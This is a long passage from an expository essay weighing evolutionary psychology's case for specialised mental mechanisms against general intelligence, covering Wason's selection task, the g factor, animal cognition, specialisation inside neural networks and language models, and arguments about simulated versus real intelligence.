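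The infants are weaker evidence for this premise than the grammar. A slow learner might eventually discover that objects are solid by bumping into them, so an early start may only save time. Incest avoidance is a better example. Children of a brother and sister are more likely to inherit serious disorders, but this pattern is statistical and appears a generation later, too late for the parents to learn from it. According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, there is considerable evidence from different cultures that people tend not to be attracted to those they grew up with. Such an aversion could reduce inbreeding even if nobody knew its purpose.

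Suppose, then, that some knowledge or preferences must be inborn. A general mechanism could still use them. The philosopher Richard Samuels made this objection in 1998, with the idea of a mind that resembles a library. The books are about particular subjects, but the reader has one way of reading them all. Wheeler and Atkinson make the same distinction between information and the mechanism that processes it, which gives four possible designs:

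| | General information | Information about one domain |
|---|---|---|
| **General mechanism** | Logic applied to truths that hold everywhere | Logic applied to inborn knowledge of snakes, faces or plants |
| **Specialised mechanism** | A snake detector supplied only with truths that hold everywhere | A snake detector supplied with knowledge of snakes |

Cosmides and Tooby reject both designs in the left-hand column. Knowing that two objects can't occupy the same space is useful, but it rarely helps an animal find food or escape from a lion. The serious dispute is between the two designs on the right, and the second premise doesn't settle it, because both include inborn knowledge. They allow that a program might hold its criteria in a database, although they still call it specialised.

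The distinction is less clear in practice than in the table. The human visual system corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset. Under the sodium lamps of a car park, the correction fails and cars of different colours all look muddy brown. This failure would occur whether the system contains information about daylight or uses a procedure suited to daylight. Still, Samuels's objection identifies a real gap in the argument, because showing that a mind needs specialised knowledge does not show that it needs a specialised way to reason with it.

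### Too many possibilities

Evolutionary psychologists try to fill this gap with the third premise. Cosmides and Tooby argue that methods that apply to every subject are weak because they leave out anything that would help with only one subject. Bayes's rule, for example, is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. It works equally well for medicine and card games, but it doesn't produce the hypotheses.

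Suppose a woman gets sick one evening after noticing 20 things during the day, including a headache, a thunderstorm and an unfamiliar kind of shellfish. If any combination of them could be the cause, there are 1,048,575 possible explanations. According to Cosmides and Tooby, people have a food-aversion system that links nausea with something they ate recently, especially if it was unfamiliar. This system makes the shellfish her main suspect without a search through the alternatives.

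A general learner need not be this helpless. She could start by considering only single causes, which would leave 20 hypotheses instead of a million. Chiappe and MacDonald add that animals use rules of thumb that hold in most domains, such as the rule that causes usually come shortly before their effects. Here, though, that rule would lead her to suspect whatever happened just before she was sick rather than the lunch she ate hours earlier. The example supports both sides, because general assumptions can shrink the search a great deal, and a specialised one can do better where they mislead.

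Chiappe and MacDonald also think that motives prevent a combinatorial explosion, because a hungry child considers only actions likely to lead to food. This helps much less than they suggest, because hunger gives the child a goal but may leave a vast number of ways to reach it. Similarly, a planner can know which tower to build without knowing which block to move first. Their reply works better when the child also remembers what has worked before.

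A related difficulty is the frame problem, which Wheeler and Atkinson, following Fodor, describe as the problem of working out which of one's beliefs may need revising when new information arrives. Checking all of them would take too long. Rules for picking the relevant beliefs don't solve the problem on their own, because something then has to pick the relevant rules. One remedy is encapsulation, which means giving a mechanism access to only a limited store of information. For example, a mechanism for recognising faces doesn't have to check whether beliefs about the price of bread are relevant if it can't access them.

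But encapsulation can protect a general mechanism too. Wheeler and Atkinson give the example of Shakey, a robot that used the STRIPS planner. Its planning method was general, but its designers gave it information only about rooms and blocks, and it succeeded in moving the blocks. General mechanisms can therefore solve at least some problems when designers or natural selection have limited the information they have to process.

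But Shakey was extremely slow, and its world hardly changed. Wheeler and Atkinson therefore distinguish between solving the problems that human ancestors faced and solving them better than rival designs did. They accept that general mechanisms might do the first but doubt that they would do the second, since Brooks's robots, which had a separate mechanism for each behaviour, were faster and more robust in ordinary surroundings. This is thin evidence because the two kinds of robot did different jobs, and avoiding furniture while collecting drink cans doesn't require the kind of planning that Shakey did.

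The third premise also creates a problem for its defenders. People can learn to read, play chess and fly aircraft, all of which involve enormous numbers of possibilities, and evolution can't have provided a dedicated program for any of them. Either programs that evolved for other tasks also help with these, or people have some other way to control the search. In either case, a mind can handle the combinatorial explosion in at least some domains for which it has no dedicated program.

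### What natural selection can build

The fourth premise is that a mutation spreads through a species only if it brings some advantage on average over many generations and across much of the species' range. Cosmides and Tooby infer that evolved programs must exploit regularities that last. For example, people usually know about what they are looking at, so a program that works out what others know from where they are looking can stay useful over many generations.

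Chiappe and MacDonald accept that selection builds specialised mechanisms for stable problems, but deny that human ancestors lived in a stable world. They cite evidence from European pollen that dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe repeatedly replaced each other over the past million years. Some shifts between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. No species could evolve a new program for each change that quickly, so individuals who could work out what to do in unfamiliar conditions would have had an advantage. Selection could favour this ability because new problems kept arising.

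This is a good answer to the claim that selection could never favour a general mechanism. Chiappe and MacDonald also mention research linking relatively large forebrains in birds with more frequent invention of new ways of foraging, such as sparrows setting off the sensors of automatic doors. Such correlations fit their theory, as does other researchers' work on a general factor in animal problem-solving. But the correlations don't show whether a larger brain contains a better general mechanism or more specialised ones.

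An unpredictable environment doesn't always favour generality either. A newborn child can't predict which language her neighbours will speak, yet Chiappe and MacDonald themselves believe that she learns it with a specialised mechanism. Rats can't predict which new foods they will find, but they have special ways of sampling them cautiously. A specialised mechanism can cope with variation as long as the kind of problem stays the same. The case for a general mechanism is strongest when even the kind of problem is new, and climate records don't show how often that happened.

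Selection can also produce general mechanisms through reuse. Wheeler and Atkinson discuss a suggestion by Lawrence Shapiro and William Epstein that an animal with eyes good enough to spot predators doesn't need new ones to recognise its relatives, and that mental abilities might acquire further uses in the same way. Wheeler and Atkinson object that when evolutionary psychologists call a mechanism general, they mean that its design suits many problems, not that it has been reused. Their reply works as a point about terminology, but if selection often puts old mechanisms to new uses, one can't infer how many mechanisms there are from how many uses they have.

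Together, the premises make a mind with no inborn structure very unlikely, and Chiappe and MacDonald accept this. But the premises don't show that most inborn structure consists of specialised reasoning programs rather than motives, knowledge and a few general abilities that use them.

### The iron law

Tooby (2015) goes further in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. His law is that a program that is clever about one subject is stupid about others. He infers that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that nobody will create it just by adding more neurons or transistors. He thinks engineers should do what evolution did and combine many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own domain and hopeless elsewhere.

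The law describes some programs well. Someone who assumes that moving things have desires will predict people and dogs better than someone who doesn't, but will be wrong about avalanches. In many other cases, what helps in one domain is merely useless in another. Cosmides and Tooby note that knowing that the names of objects are nouns won't help anyone avoid a venomous snake, but it won't make avoiding one harder either. Some knowledge even helps in several domains. A farmer who learns to count sheep can also count coins. The law is therefore true of only some programs, unless "stupid" just means "not helped".

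Even if every specialised program did worse elsewhere, there could still be a master algorithm. A learning procedure might produce specialised skills without being a specialist in any of their subjects. Language models are relevant evidence, since they acquire many skills from broadly similar training. Tooby also says that as engineers bundle programs together, the area in which the collection is clever grows and the area in which it is stupid shrinks, though never to nothing. But the bundle is itself a program, so if adding a part makes it better at some things and no worse at others, the law doesn't hold for the bundle. These objections don't rule out the weaker and more plausible claim that no finite system will be good at everything.

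### Who chooses the specialist?

A bundle works only if each problem reaches the right program. Tooby recognises this, and says the system must identify where activating each program does more good than harm. He gives the example of being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where terror at the drop conflicted with the need to climb to safety, even though both programs suited the situation.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor based an objection on the need to choose. Suppose the mind has a program for detecting cheats that operates only on social exchanges. Something must first identify the situation as a social exchange. If a friend borrows a ladder and doesn't return it, he may be cheating, or he may have thought it was a gift. The mechanism that identifies exchanges must also process situations that aren't exchanges, so it is less specialised than the program it serves.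 If another specialised mechanism does the sorting, the same question arises about how its inputs are selected.

Simple cues, even imperfect ones, can stop the regress in some cases. Cosmides and Tooby say that eyes and self-propelled movement activate the system for working out what others think, which is why people seldom attribute goals to boulders. It is harder to see how this would work for the borrowed ladder, because no shape or sound distinguishes a loan from a gift. Learned cues and several specialised systems working at once might be enough, but this is a hypothesis. Nettle and Scott-Phillips observe that evolutionary psychologists have studied how such systems fit together less thoroughly than the systems themselves.

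The objection is strongest against the view that the mind has only narrow, specialised mechanisms. It is weaker if the mind also has some broad mechanisms for recognising situations, and Cosmides and Tooby allow for these. They say general methods of inference can be useful when specialised mechanisms supply the material and limit the search.

### What is a module?

Both sides often call specialised programs "modules", which has made the dispute harder to follow. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor used the word for mechanisms with a cluster of features, including speed, automatic operation and, above all, encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them, apparently because her visual system can't use that knowledge.

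Chiappe and MacDonald use "module" in close to Fodor's sense. They argue that working memory, which holds information in mind while someone uses it, isn't a module, because it is slow and conscious and can draw on any kind of information. Cosmides and Tooby use "module" more loosely, as one of several names for an evolved circuit with a function, along with "instinct", "cognitive program" and "mental adaptation". In this sense, a mechanism can be a module without being fast or encapsulated.

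Working memory may be general in one sense and specialised in the other. It can hold a telephone number, a chess position or the details of a quarrel, so it is general in the subjects it deals with. But it may have evolved for one function, keeping a few items available for further use. Showing that it isn't encapsulated would refute the claim that it is a module in Fodor's sense, but not the claim that it has a specialised function.

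Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban argued in 2006 that much criticism of evolutionary psychology rested on this confusion, and proposed defining modules by functional specialisation. David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the field should abandon the word "module". They thought people were mixing levels of explanation, since some were describing what a person can consciously control or know about and others were describing the machinery that makes this possible.

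Barrett and Kurzban's definition removes some bad objections but also makes the thesis less bold. If a module is any mechanism with a function, then a general learning mechanism that evolved to deal with novelty would be a module too, and almost nobody would deny that the mind has many modules. The claim that human intelligence consists mainly of programs that each handle one subject is much more interesting and much easier to refute.

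### Improvising with specialists

Cosmides and Tooby still have to explain how the !Kung hunter came to use his poison. They describe this as a puzzle about rules. A program can respond to a situation only by treating it as a member of some class, and selection builds programs only for classes that recur, so it is unclear how such programs could produce behaviour that fits a single, unusual situation.

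Cosmides and Tooby's first answer is that a situation can be a new combination of familiar elements. A person might classify the same man as a heavy object, an animal, someone's son and a possible ally, and different specialised mental mechanisms can then work on each description. A mind with 100 categories could form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If this answer is right, people should find it harder to improvise when the elements themselves are unfamiliar, and Cosmides and Tooby think they do.

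The second answer is about the information used in improvisation, much of which is true only in some places, at some times or in someone's opinion. Someone who learns that the mushrooms here are edible may die by relying on that three miles away. If Bo believes that his arrows are at the camp, but a thief has hidden them by the stream, his belief helps predict where he will go but not where the arrows are. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind has a "scope syntax", a system that attaches markers to such information. The markers limit where a piece of information can go and which inferences can use it. Information without a marker is treated as plain fact and can be used anywhere.

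They illustrate it with a hunter who wants to catch a monkey in a tree. One branch of the tree nearly touches a branch of the next. With some of the steps filled in, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Fact: the monkey is in the tree, and it can cross to the next tree along the branches.
2. Suppose I climb the trunk. The monkey will escape along the branches.
3. Suppose I come across the branches instead. The monkey will escape down the trunk.
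4. Suppose the neighbouring branch were not there. The monkey could not escape that way.
5. Suppose I break that branch first and then climb the trunk. The monkey will be trapped.

In steps 4 and 5, the hunter reasons about a world without the branch while still knowing that the branch is there. The marker "suppose" separates what he imagines from what he knows. If he remembered the missing branch in step 4 as a fact, he would climb the trunk at once and lose the monkey. If he couldn't reason from a false statement at all, he would never discover why he should break the branch. By reasoning from the supposition, he learns what to do and in what order. Once he has broken the branch, the supposition is true, so he can drop the marker and treat the conclusions that depended on it as ordinary expectations about the hunt.

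Specialised mechanisms contribute to every step. One might predict how the monkey will react, and another whether the branch will break. The scope syntax lets them work on an imagined scene without confusing it with the real one. This is a plausible account of what a planner needs, and it applies equally to fiction, deception and guesses about other people's beliefs.

Chiappe and MacDonald object that an ability to reason about suppositions on any subject is a general ability. They are right about the range of subjects, but Cosmides and Tooby could reply that a scope syntax still has one specialised function, controlling where information goes. This part of the disagreement is therefore largely about the word "general". Still, because a scope syntax works on any subject, Cosmides and Tooby's explanation of improvisation relies on more than a collection of mechanisms each limited to a narrow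 subject.

A second objection is that people often solve new problems by ignoring local detail. Chiappe and MacDonald give the example of comparing sound to water waves. Both spread out from a source, and a water wave bounces back from a wall, so one might guess that sound does too. Someone who kept every fact about water labelled "water only" would never make this guess. However, scope markers need not be permanent, and Cosmides and Tooby say that human minds let information from different domains interact unusually freely. A thinker could suppose that sound behaves like water and test the conclusion before believing it.

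A scope syntax explains how the hunter can safely think about breaking the branch, but not where good suppositions like this one come from. He could also have imagined the tree without leaves, a monkey with a broken arm or a net that he doesn't own. The more categories he can combine, the more scenes he can imagine, so imagination faces the same explosion of possibilities that was supposed to make general reasoning hopeless. Cosmides and Tooby expect specialised mechanisms to control it, but they call their answers tentative and suspect that nobody yet has a full account.

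## Evidence for specialised and general mechanisms

Arguments about which mental mechanisms were likely to evolve can't establish which ones did. Much of the experimental evidence for specialised mechanisms comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Defenders of general intelligence rely more on correlations between scores on different tests. Neural networks now provide another kind of evidence, because researchers know how they trained the networks and can look inside them.

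### Wason's four cards

Four cards show A, G, 7 and 8. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that any card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the claim is true of these four?

The answer is A and 8. The claim would be false if the A had a number other than 7 on its back, or if the 8 had an A. The G doesn't matter because the claim is only about cards with an A. The 7 doesn't matter because the claim allows other letters to go with a 7. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that only about 10 percent of people get this right. Most pick A and 7, or just A.

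These mistakes are less foolish than they sound. Suppose the A and the 8 each independently have a 50% chance of refuting the claim. Someone who checks just the A will be wrong only when the A fits the claim and the 8 doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time.

People do much better when the cards represent customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Psychologists write both rules as "if P, then Q", and the right answer is always P and not-Q:

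| Card | Letters and numbers | Drinkers | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | drinking beer | yes |
| not-P | G | drinking Coke | no |
| Q | 7 | aged 22 | no |
| not-Q | 8 | aged 16 | yes |

Most people know about drinking ages, but familiarity alone does not seem to explain the difference. Rules that state what people may or must do can help even when they are unfamiliar, and familiar rules often fail to help if they only describe the world.

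### Looking for cheats

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) proposed an evolutionary explanation. Social exchange, or cooperation for mutual benefit, can't last unless people notice those who take the benefit and give nothing back. She therefore expected people to do well when the rule is a social contract, which allows someone a benefit only if they meet a requirement.

One of her rules concerned an invented people: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one version of the story, cassava is an aphrodisiac reserved for married men, and only married men have tattoos. With this version, 75 percent of participants picked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, compared with 21 percent when the story presented the same rule as a description of what different men ate.

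Cosmides also reversed the contract to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logic now requires checking the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava, though neither can be cheating. In two experiments, 67 and 75 percent of participants picked the possible cheats instead. When the reversed rule was only a description, at most 4 percent made that choice.

Sperber and his colleagues think the reversed rules were awkward in context. But Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found a similar effect in 1992 with a more natural rule, that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. When participants took the employee's point of view, 75 percent checked those who had worked at the weekend and those who hadn't had a day off. When they took the employer's, 61 percent checked those who hadn't worked at the weekend and those who had taken a day off.

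Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) later tried to show that the mechanism is narrower than a general alertness to broken rules. They found that people look for violations of a social contract when these would probably reveal someone who intends to cheat, but not when the violation would be accidental, bring the violator no benefit, or be difficult to commit.

### The patient R.M.

If detecting cheats depends on its own mechanism, brain damage might impair it while sparing similar kinds of reasoning. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes R.M., a man whose brain was injured on both sides in a bicycle accident at age 25. The researchers gave him selection problems about social contracts and about precautions, such as the rule that anyone who works with toxic chemicals must wear a safety mask. Both kinds of rule state what people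 must do, and 37 people without brain damage found the two kinds of problem equally difficult.

R.M. solved 70 percent of the precaution problems, about the same as the comparison group's 71 percent. He solved only 39 percent of the social contract problems, while the group solved 70 percent. The gap between his two scores was about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the group's average gap. His family said he didn't realise when people were taking advantage of him.

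The amount of damage doesn't explain the result. Stone and colleagues tested two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas, one of whom had lost more tissue than R.M., and neither showed a significant gap. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since R.M. wasn't especially likely to miss the problems that healthy people found hard. But he is one patient, and Stone and colleagues say the case would be much stronger with a second patient who showed the reverse pattern.

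It is also unclear which mechanism R.M. had lost. He had trouble recognising words for mental states and noticing when someone in a story had accidentally said something tactless. Detecting cheating often involves working out what someone intends, while checking for a safety mask does not. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, a brain-imaging study by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, found that reasoning about social exchange engages brain areas used for thinking about other minds, and that reasoning about precautions doesn't. R.M.'s results therefore support a mechanism for understanding people at least as well as they support one for catching cheats. Both would be specialised mechanisms, but Cosmides's theory requires one for catching cheats.

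Even a clear separation in an adult brain doesn't show that natural selection produced it, and Stone and colleagues state that their test is neutral about origins. For example, a stroke can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak and write, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for a dedicated reading program to have evolved.

### What people take the rule to mean

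Sperber and his colleagues think the puzzle mainly tests how people understand a statement. They argue that listeners draw conclusions from what they hear, starting with the easiest, and stop when the statement seems relevant enough. A statement is more relevant when its conclusions matter more to the listener and take less effort to reach.

For example, suppose Peter suggests buying some cheap champagne, and Mary answers that if it is real champagne, it is expensive. She is denying that cheap champagne exists. To check her claim, Peter would naturally look at bottles of champagne and at cheap bottles, which correspond to the P and not-Q cards. When the rule is about letters and numbers, nobody has made a suggestion for it to contradict. People tend to take it as implying that there are cards with both an A and a 7, so they turn over the A and the 7.

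If this is right, people should solve the puzzle on any subject once the story makes the rule sound like a denial. In one of four experiments, the prince of an imaginary country with no unemployment benefits claims that it has no serious economic problems. One group checked his statement that if a person is of working age, they have a job, which sounds like a denial that there is unemployment. Another group checked his statement that if a person is over 65, they have no job, which denies nothing in particular. Both groups saw the same story and the same cards, but 70 percent of the first group answered correctly, compared with only 25 percent of the second.

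Another experiment used a single abstract rule, that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. Some participants read that a machine had been printing the wrong letters after a 6 and that the man in charge had just fixed it, which gave them a reason to care about exceptions. Some read that the only possible letters were A and E, which made an exception easy to picture. With both kinds of help, 57 percent answered correctly, compared with 38 percent with either one alone and 5 percent with neither. Two further experiments gave 78 against 26 percent and 65 against 16 percent. Each group had at most 27 people, but the effects are large and consistent.

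None of these rules was a social contract, so good performance doesn't require a mechanism for detecting cheats. The same account covers drinkers in a bar, because a rule about age forbids under-age drinking and it is mainly the exceptions that matter. It also covers the employer, who cares whether anyone who takes a day off has worked at the weekend, as the unstated half of the bargain requires.

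Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, argue that the relevance results follow from a more basic principle, that people choose the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Someone who suspects that a mushroom causes a rash will usually learn more by asking people with the rash what they ate than by asking people without it, because so many people have no rash. Picking Q can therefore be sensible in ordinary life, even though it counts as a mistake in the puzzle.

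Sperber and colleagues had already raised a difficulty for Oaksford and Chater's theory, which implies that people should pick the not-Q card less often when P is rarer. In one of the relevance experiments, a character doubts that men will volunteer to look after children, and bets that any man who does is married. Her doubt should make male volunteers seem rarer than in the other version, where she bets that any man who volunteers has dark hair. Yet 76 percent of participants picked the not-Q card in the first version and about 30 percent in the second.

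### What the selection task can still show

Sperber and colleagues think a mechanism for detecting cheats may well exist, partly because languages have so many words for particular kinds of wrongdoing. But they argue that the ordinary process of understanding a statement would produce the same choices whether or not such a mechanism contributed to them.

Later work strengthened this objection. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) showed that people can make mostly right or mostly wrong choices with the same rule, both when they are testing whether it is true and when they are testing whether anyone has broken it. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, a reply to Cosmides, Tooby and their colleague Laurence Fiddick, Sperber and Girotto add that some versions of the puzzle hardly test reasoning. Anyone told to look for people who took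 a benefit without meeting the condition for it can pick the cards that might show such a person and ignore the "if" in the rule.

The high success rate on social contracts is weak evidence for a specialised mechanism. Comparisons between closely matched rules are better evidence. Precautions and social contracts both forbid something that matters, and relevance theory gives no obvious reason why R.M. should have understood precautions but not social contracts. A defender of the theory could say that he no longer saw why cheating matters, but would need independent evidence for this. The task is still useful for finding such contrasts, though other methods are needed to explain them.

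### Correlations between tests

The main evidence for general ability in people is that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, the pattern that *g* summarises. A general mechanism that all the tests draw on could explain this pattern, but so could specialised abilities, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share 25 on average. If every ability counts equally, their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no ability contributes to every test.

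Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, mentions other possibilities. The psychologist Arthur Jensen linked *g* to the speed and efficiency of mental processing, which could affect many specialised mechanisms at once. According to Han van der Maas and his colleagues, separate abilities may help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges her vocabulary. The correlations fit all these theories, so we can't tell from them how many mechanisms a mind has.

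Scott Barry Kaufman and his colleagues found both kinds of evidence in a 2011 study. They gave 112 people 70 selection problems. On average, people did better on social contracts and precautions than on arbitrary rules, as evolutionary psychologists would expect. But people who did well on one kind of problem also tended to do well on the others, and performance on all of them was related to *g*. A specialised mechanism could make social contracts easier for everyone, while general differences in attention or memory affect how well each person does.

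### General intelligence in animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence from other species in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). Some of the best evidence comes from mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including finding their way and avoiding a threat, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation in their performance. The evidence from primates is less consistent. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 two-year-old children, they found no single general factor in either group.

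Burkart and her co-authors concluded that rodents and primates probably do have general intelligence, but that researchers need to check their interpretation of a general factor in animals. They also proposed that some specialised skills develop with largely fixed content, while others are learned with effort and become automatic with practice. A skilled adult may therefore have a fast, specialised mechanism that a general ability produced.

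David Shuker and several co-authors argued in a commentary that a general factor is a statistical pattern in behaviour, and doesn't warrant conclusions about the cognitive processes behind it or how they evolved. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea argued that animals may solve many of the tasks in a test battery by associative learning, so that a fast learner does well on all of them, while people often solve theirs by grasping a rule. The same statistical pattern could then have different causes in mice and in people. Burkart and her co-authors called for further checks themselves, which suggests that they would accept much of this, but these objections leave their conclusion about general intelligence less secure than the correlations make it appear.

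Watching how an animal solves a new problem might tell us more. Chiappe and MacDonald cite Bernd Heinrich's experiments with ravens, in which meat hung from a perch on a long string. To get it, a bird had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat. Some ravens managed this soon after first seeing the string, and Heinrich thought they had tried out the steps in their heads. However, Alex Taylor and colleagues found in 2010 that New Caledonian crows did much worse on a similar task when they couldn't easily see the meat getting closer. This suggests that seeing it get closer may reward each pull, so the birds need not imagine the whole sequence.

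### Is general intelligence an adaptation to novelty?

In 2004 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa tried to reconcile *g* with specialised mechanisms by suggesting that general intelligence is itself one, for solving problems that are new in evolutionary terms. One of his examples is a lightning strike that sets fire to a tree near a camp. No ancestor had a ready response, and those who could work one out would have been more likely to survive. He concluded that more intelligent people should do better at new problems but not at ancient ones such as finding a mate or recognising a cheat.

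Kaufman's results count against this, because *g* was related to performance on social contracts as well as on arbitrary rules. Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan made a more basic objection in 2006. An adaptation is something that typical members of a species share, such as an eye, while *g* describes how people differ. Even a perfect account of those differences need not describe anything inside each person. Suppose richer families have bigger kitchens, bedrooms and garages. Wealth might then account for most of the differences between their houses, even though it isn't part of any house.

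This objection defeats the step from *g* to an evolved mechanism, but it doesn't show that people have no general mechanism. Kanazawa could restate his theory without mentioning *g*. He would then face the objection, made by Koenigshofer and several other critics, that natural selection needs conditions that recur. Koenigshofer argues that if new problems came up often enough for selection to work on them, something about them wasn't new. Lars Penke and colleagues add that "everything our ancestors didn't meet" isn't a coherent kind of problem, because such problems may have nothing in common.

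The example of the immune system suggests that these objections are weaker than they seem. The immune system can make antibodies against molecules that no ancestor ever met, and its main task is to recognise whatever doesn't belong to the body, which is also a category defined by exclusion. But it can do this because invading molecules are alike in some respects, such as having shapes that an antibody can stick to. Any mechanism for solving new problems likewise needs those problems to have something in common. Koenigshofer suggests that they share abstract relations, including similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to occur together. For example, the burning tree was a new problem that involved a familiar pattern, the spread of fire to whatever is dry and nearby. This is a better theory than Kanazawa's, but the mechanism it describes is general in the usual sense,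 because causes and similarities occur in every subject.

### General training and benchmark scores

In 2015 Tooby advised engineers to combine many narrow programs, but the developers of language models have mostly trained one network on text about almost every subject. It can translate, write software and explain tax law, though nobody wrote a separate program for any of these. Developers do choose examples and rewards for particular subjects, such as mathematics, but they use much the same method to adjust the network in each case. This is strong evidence against Tooby's advice.

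Mixtral, a language model that Mistral AI released in 2023, looks more like the bundle he recommended. Each of its layers contains eight groups of units called experts, and a small component, trained along with the rest, sends each word or part of a word to two of them. The developers checked whether experts specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found hardly any sign of it. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax. Training may therefore not divide the work into the domains that people would choose, even in a network built from separate experts.

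Researchers have also looked for something like *g* in language models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found positive correlations and a strong general factor. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, better fitted the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI found one large general component across a wider range of benchmarks. He also found a smaller one that he called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

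A general factor across models is not very surprising. Some models are much larger than others and had more and better training data, which improves most scores at once. Many also share data or are variants of the same original network, so they are less independent than people. Borsboom and Dolan's point applies here too, because a factor that separates good models from bad ones need not correspond to a general mechanism inside any of them.

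### Specialised parts inside networks

Researchers can disable any part of a neural network and measure the effect, which they cannot do with a person. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, without requiring it to keep the two tasks separate. Disabling the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and disabling the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. A single learning procedure had produced the two-way separation that Stone and colleagues hoped to find in patients.

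Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found similar specialisation in language models. Using a method from brain imaging, they identified the units that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other minds. Some models seemed to have them and others didn't, so training doesn't always produce the same divisions.

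A part can be specialised for one job that comes up in many subjects. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. They found the second pathway active in other settings, including one where the model had to work out the year of a journal article by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. Working memory, on Cosmides and Tooby's view of modules, could be specialised in the same way.

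These results show that general learning can produce specialised parts, so finding one in an adult mind doesn't show that it evolved. Even if a general method can learn many skills, the finished system may work differently on different subjects. The human mind could have begun with a few general learning methods and developed hundreds of specialised parts, or it could have inherited many of those parts.

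### How far machines are evidence about people

Networks can show that one way of producing intelligence is possible, but people may have acquired theirs in another. Language models pose a further problem because they learn from human writing. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, do better on Wason's puzzle with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The models have no evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, but they may have picked up the pattern from text by people who do have one. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a general learner would develop the pattern without such text.

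Systems that learn without human examples avoid this problem. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by starting from the rules and playing against itself. It used the same learning method for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the general method produced three specialised players. The games are also an easy case for a general method, because their rules are exact and every game ends with a clear result.

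The other problem is that machines have not faced natural selection. Cosmides and Tooby's argument is about animals that have one short life, limited energy and few chances to recover from a mistake. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games of chess against itself, and losing did it no harm. An animal that had to learn about snakes by trial and error would probably die in one of its first attempts.

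## Imitation, simulation and the lookup table

A system might solve problems in every subject, with one mechanism or with hundreds, and a critic could still say that it only imitates intelligence. The philosopher John Haugeland's comparison of two kinds of artificial diamond, in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), helps show what this might mean. Synthetic diamonds, which are made in factories, have the same carbon structure as mined diamonds and therefore are diamonds. Simulated diamonds, such as cubic zirconia, are ersatz because they are a different substance that only looks similar.

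A jeweller can detect cubic zirconia with a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. Moissanite, another diamond substitute, conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many of these probes, but a jeweller can check for other differences. These tests work because everyone agrees what diamond is made of. But nobody has found a structure that all intelligent things share, and intelligence may not have one.

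### Storms and sums

Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. He thought a simulated mind was no more a mind than a simulated storm is a storm. But a laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. The simulated calculator has no plastic keys, but if it shows 12 after someone enters 7 and 5, it has produced their actual sum.

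Simulating a storm differs from simulating addition because a storm's effects depend on water and wind, while addition depends only on the right relation between numbers. On the goal-based definition, much of intelligence resembles addition. If a simulated navigator finds a route across an accurate map of London, a real person can walk it, and a simulated mathematician's valid proof proves its theorem. If intelligence requires conscious understanding, though, it may resemble the storm, because consciousness might depend on what brains are made of. Each comparison is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already hold the matching view of intelligence.

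Part of the dispute is about words. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and we learn nothing about submarines from this. Rapaport notes that a word's meaning can widen, as that of "computer" did. In his 1936 paper, Turing used it only for people who calculated, but by 1950 he was writing about both human and digital computers. "Think" may be changing in the same way, but a change in usage wouldn't show that machines have whatever the critics say they lack.

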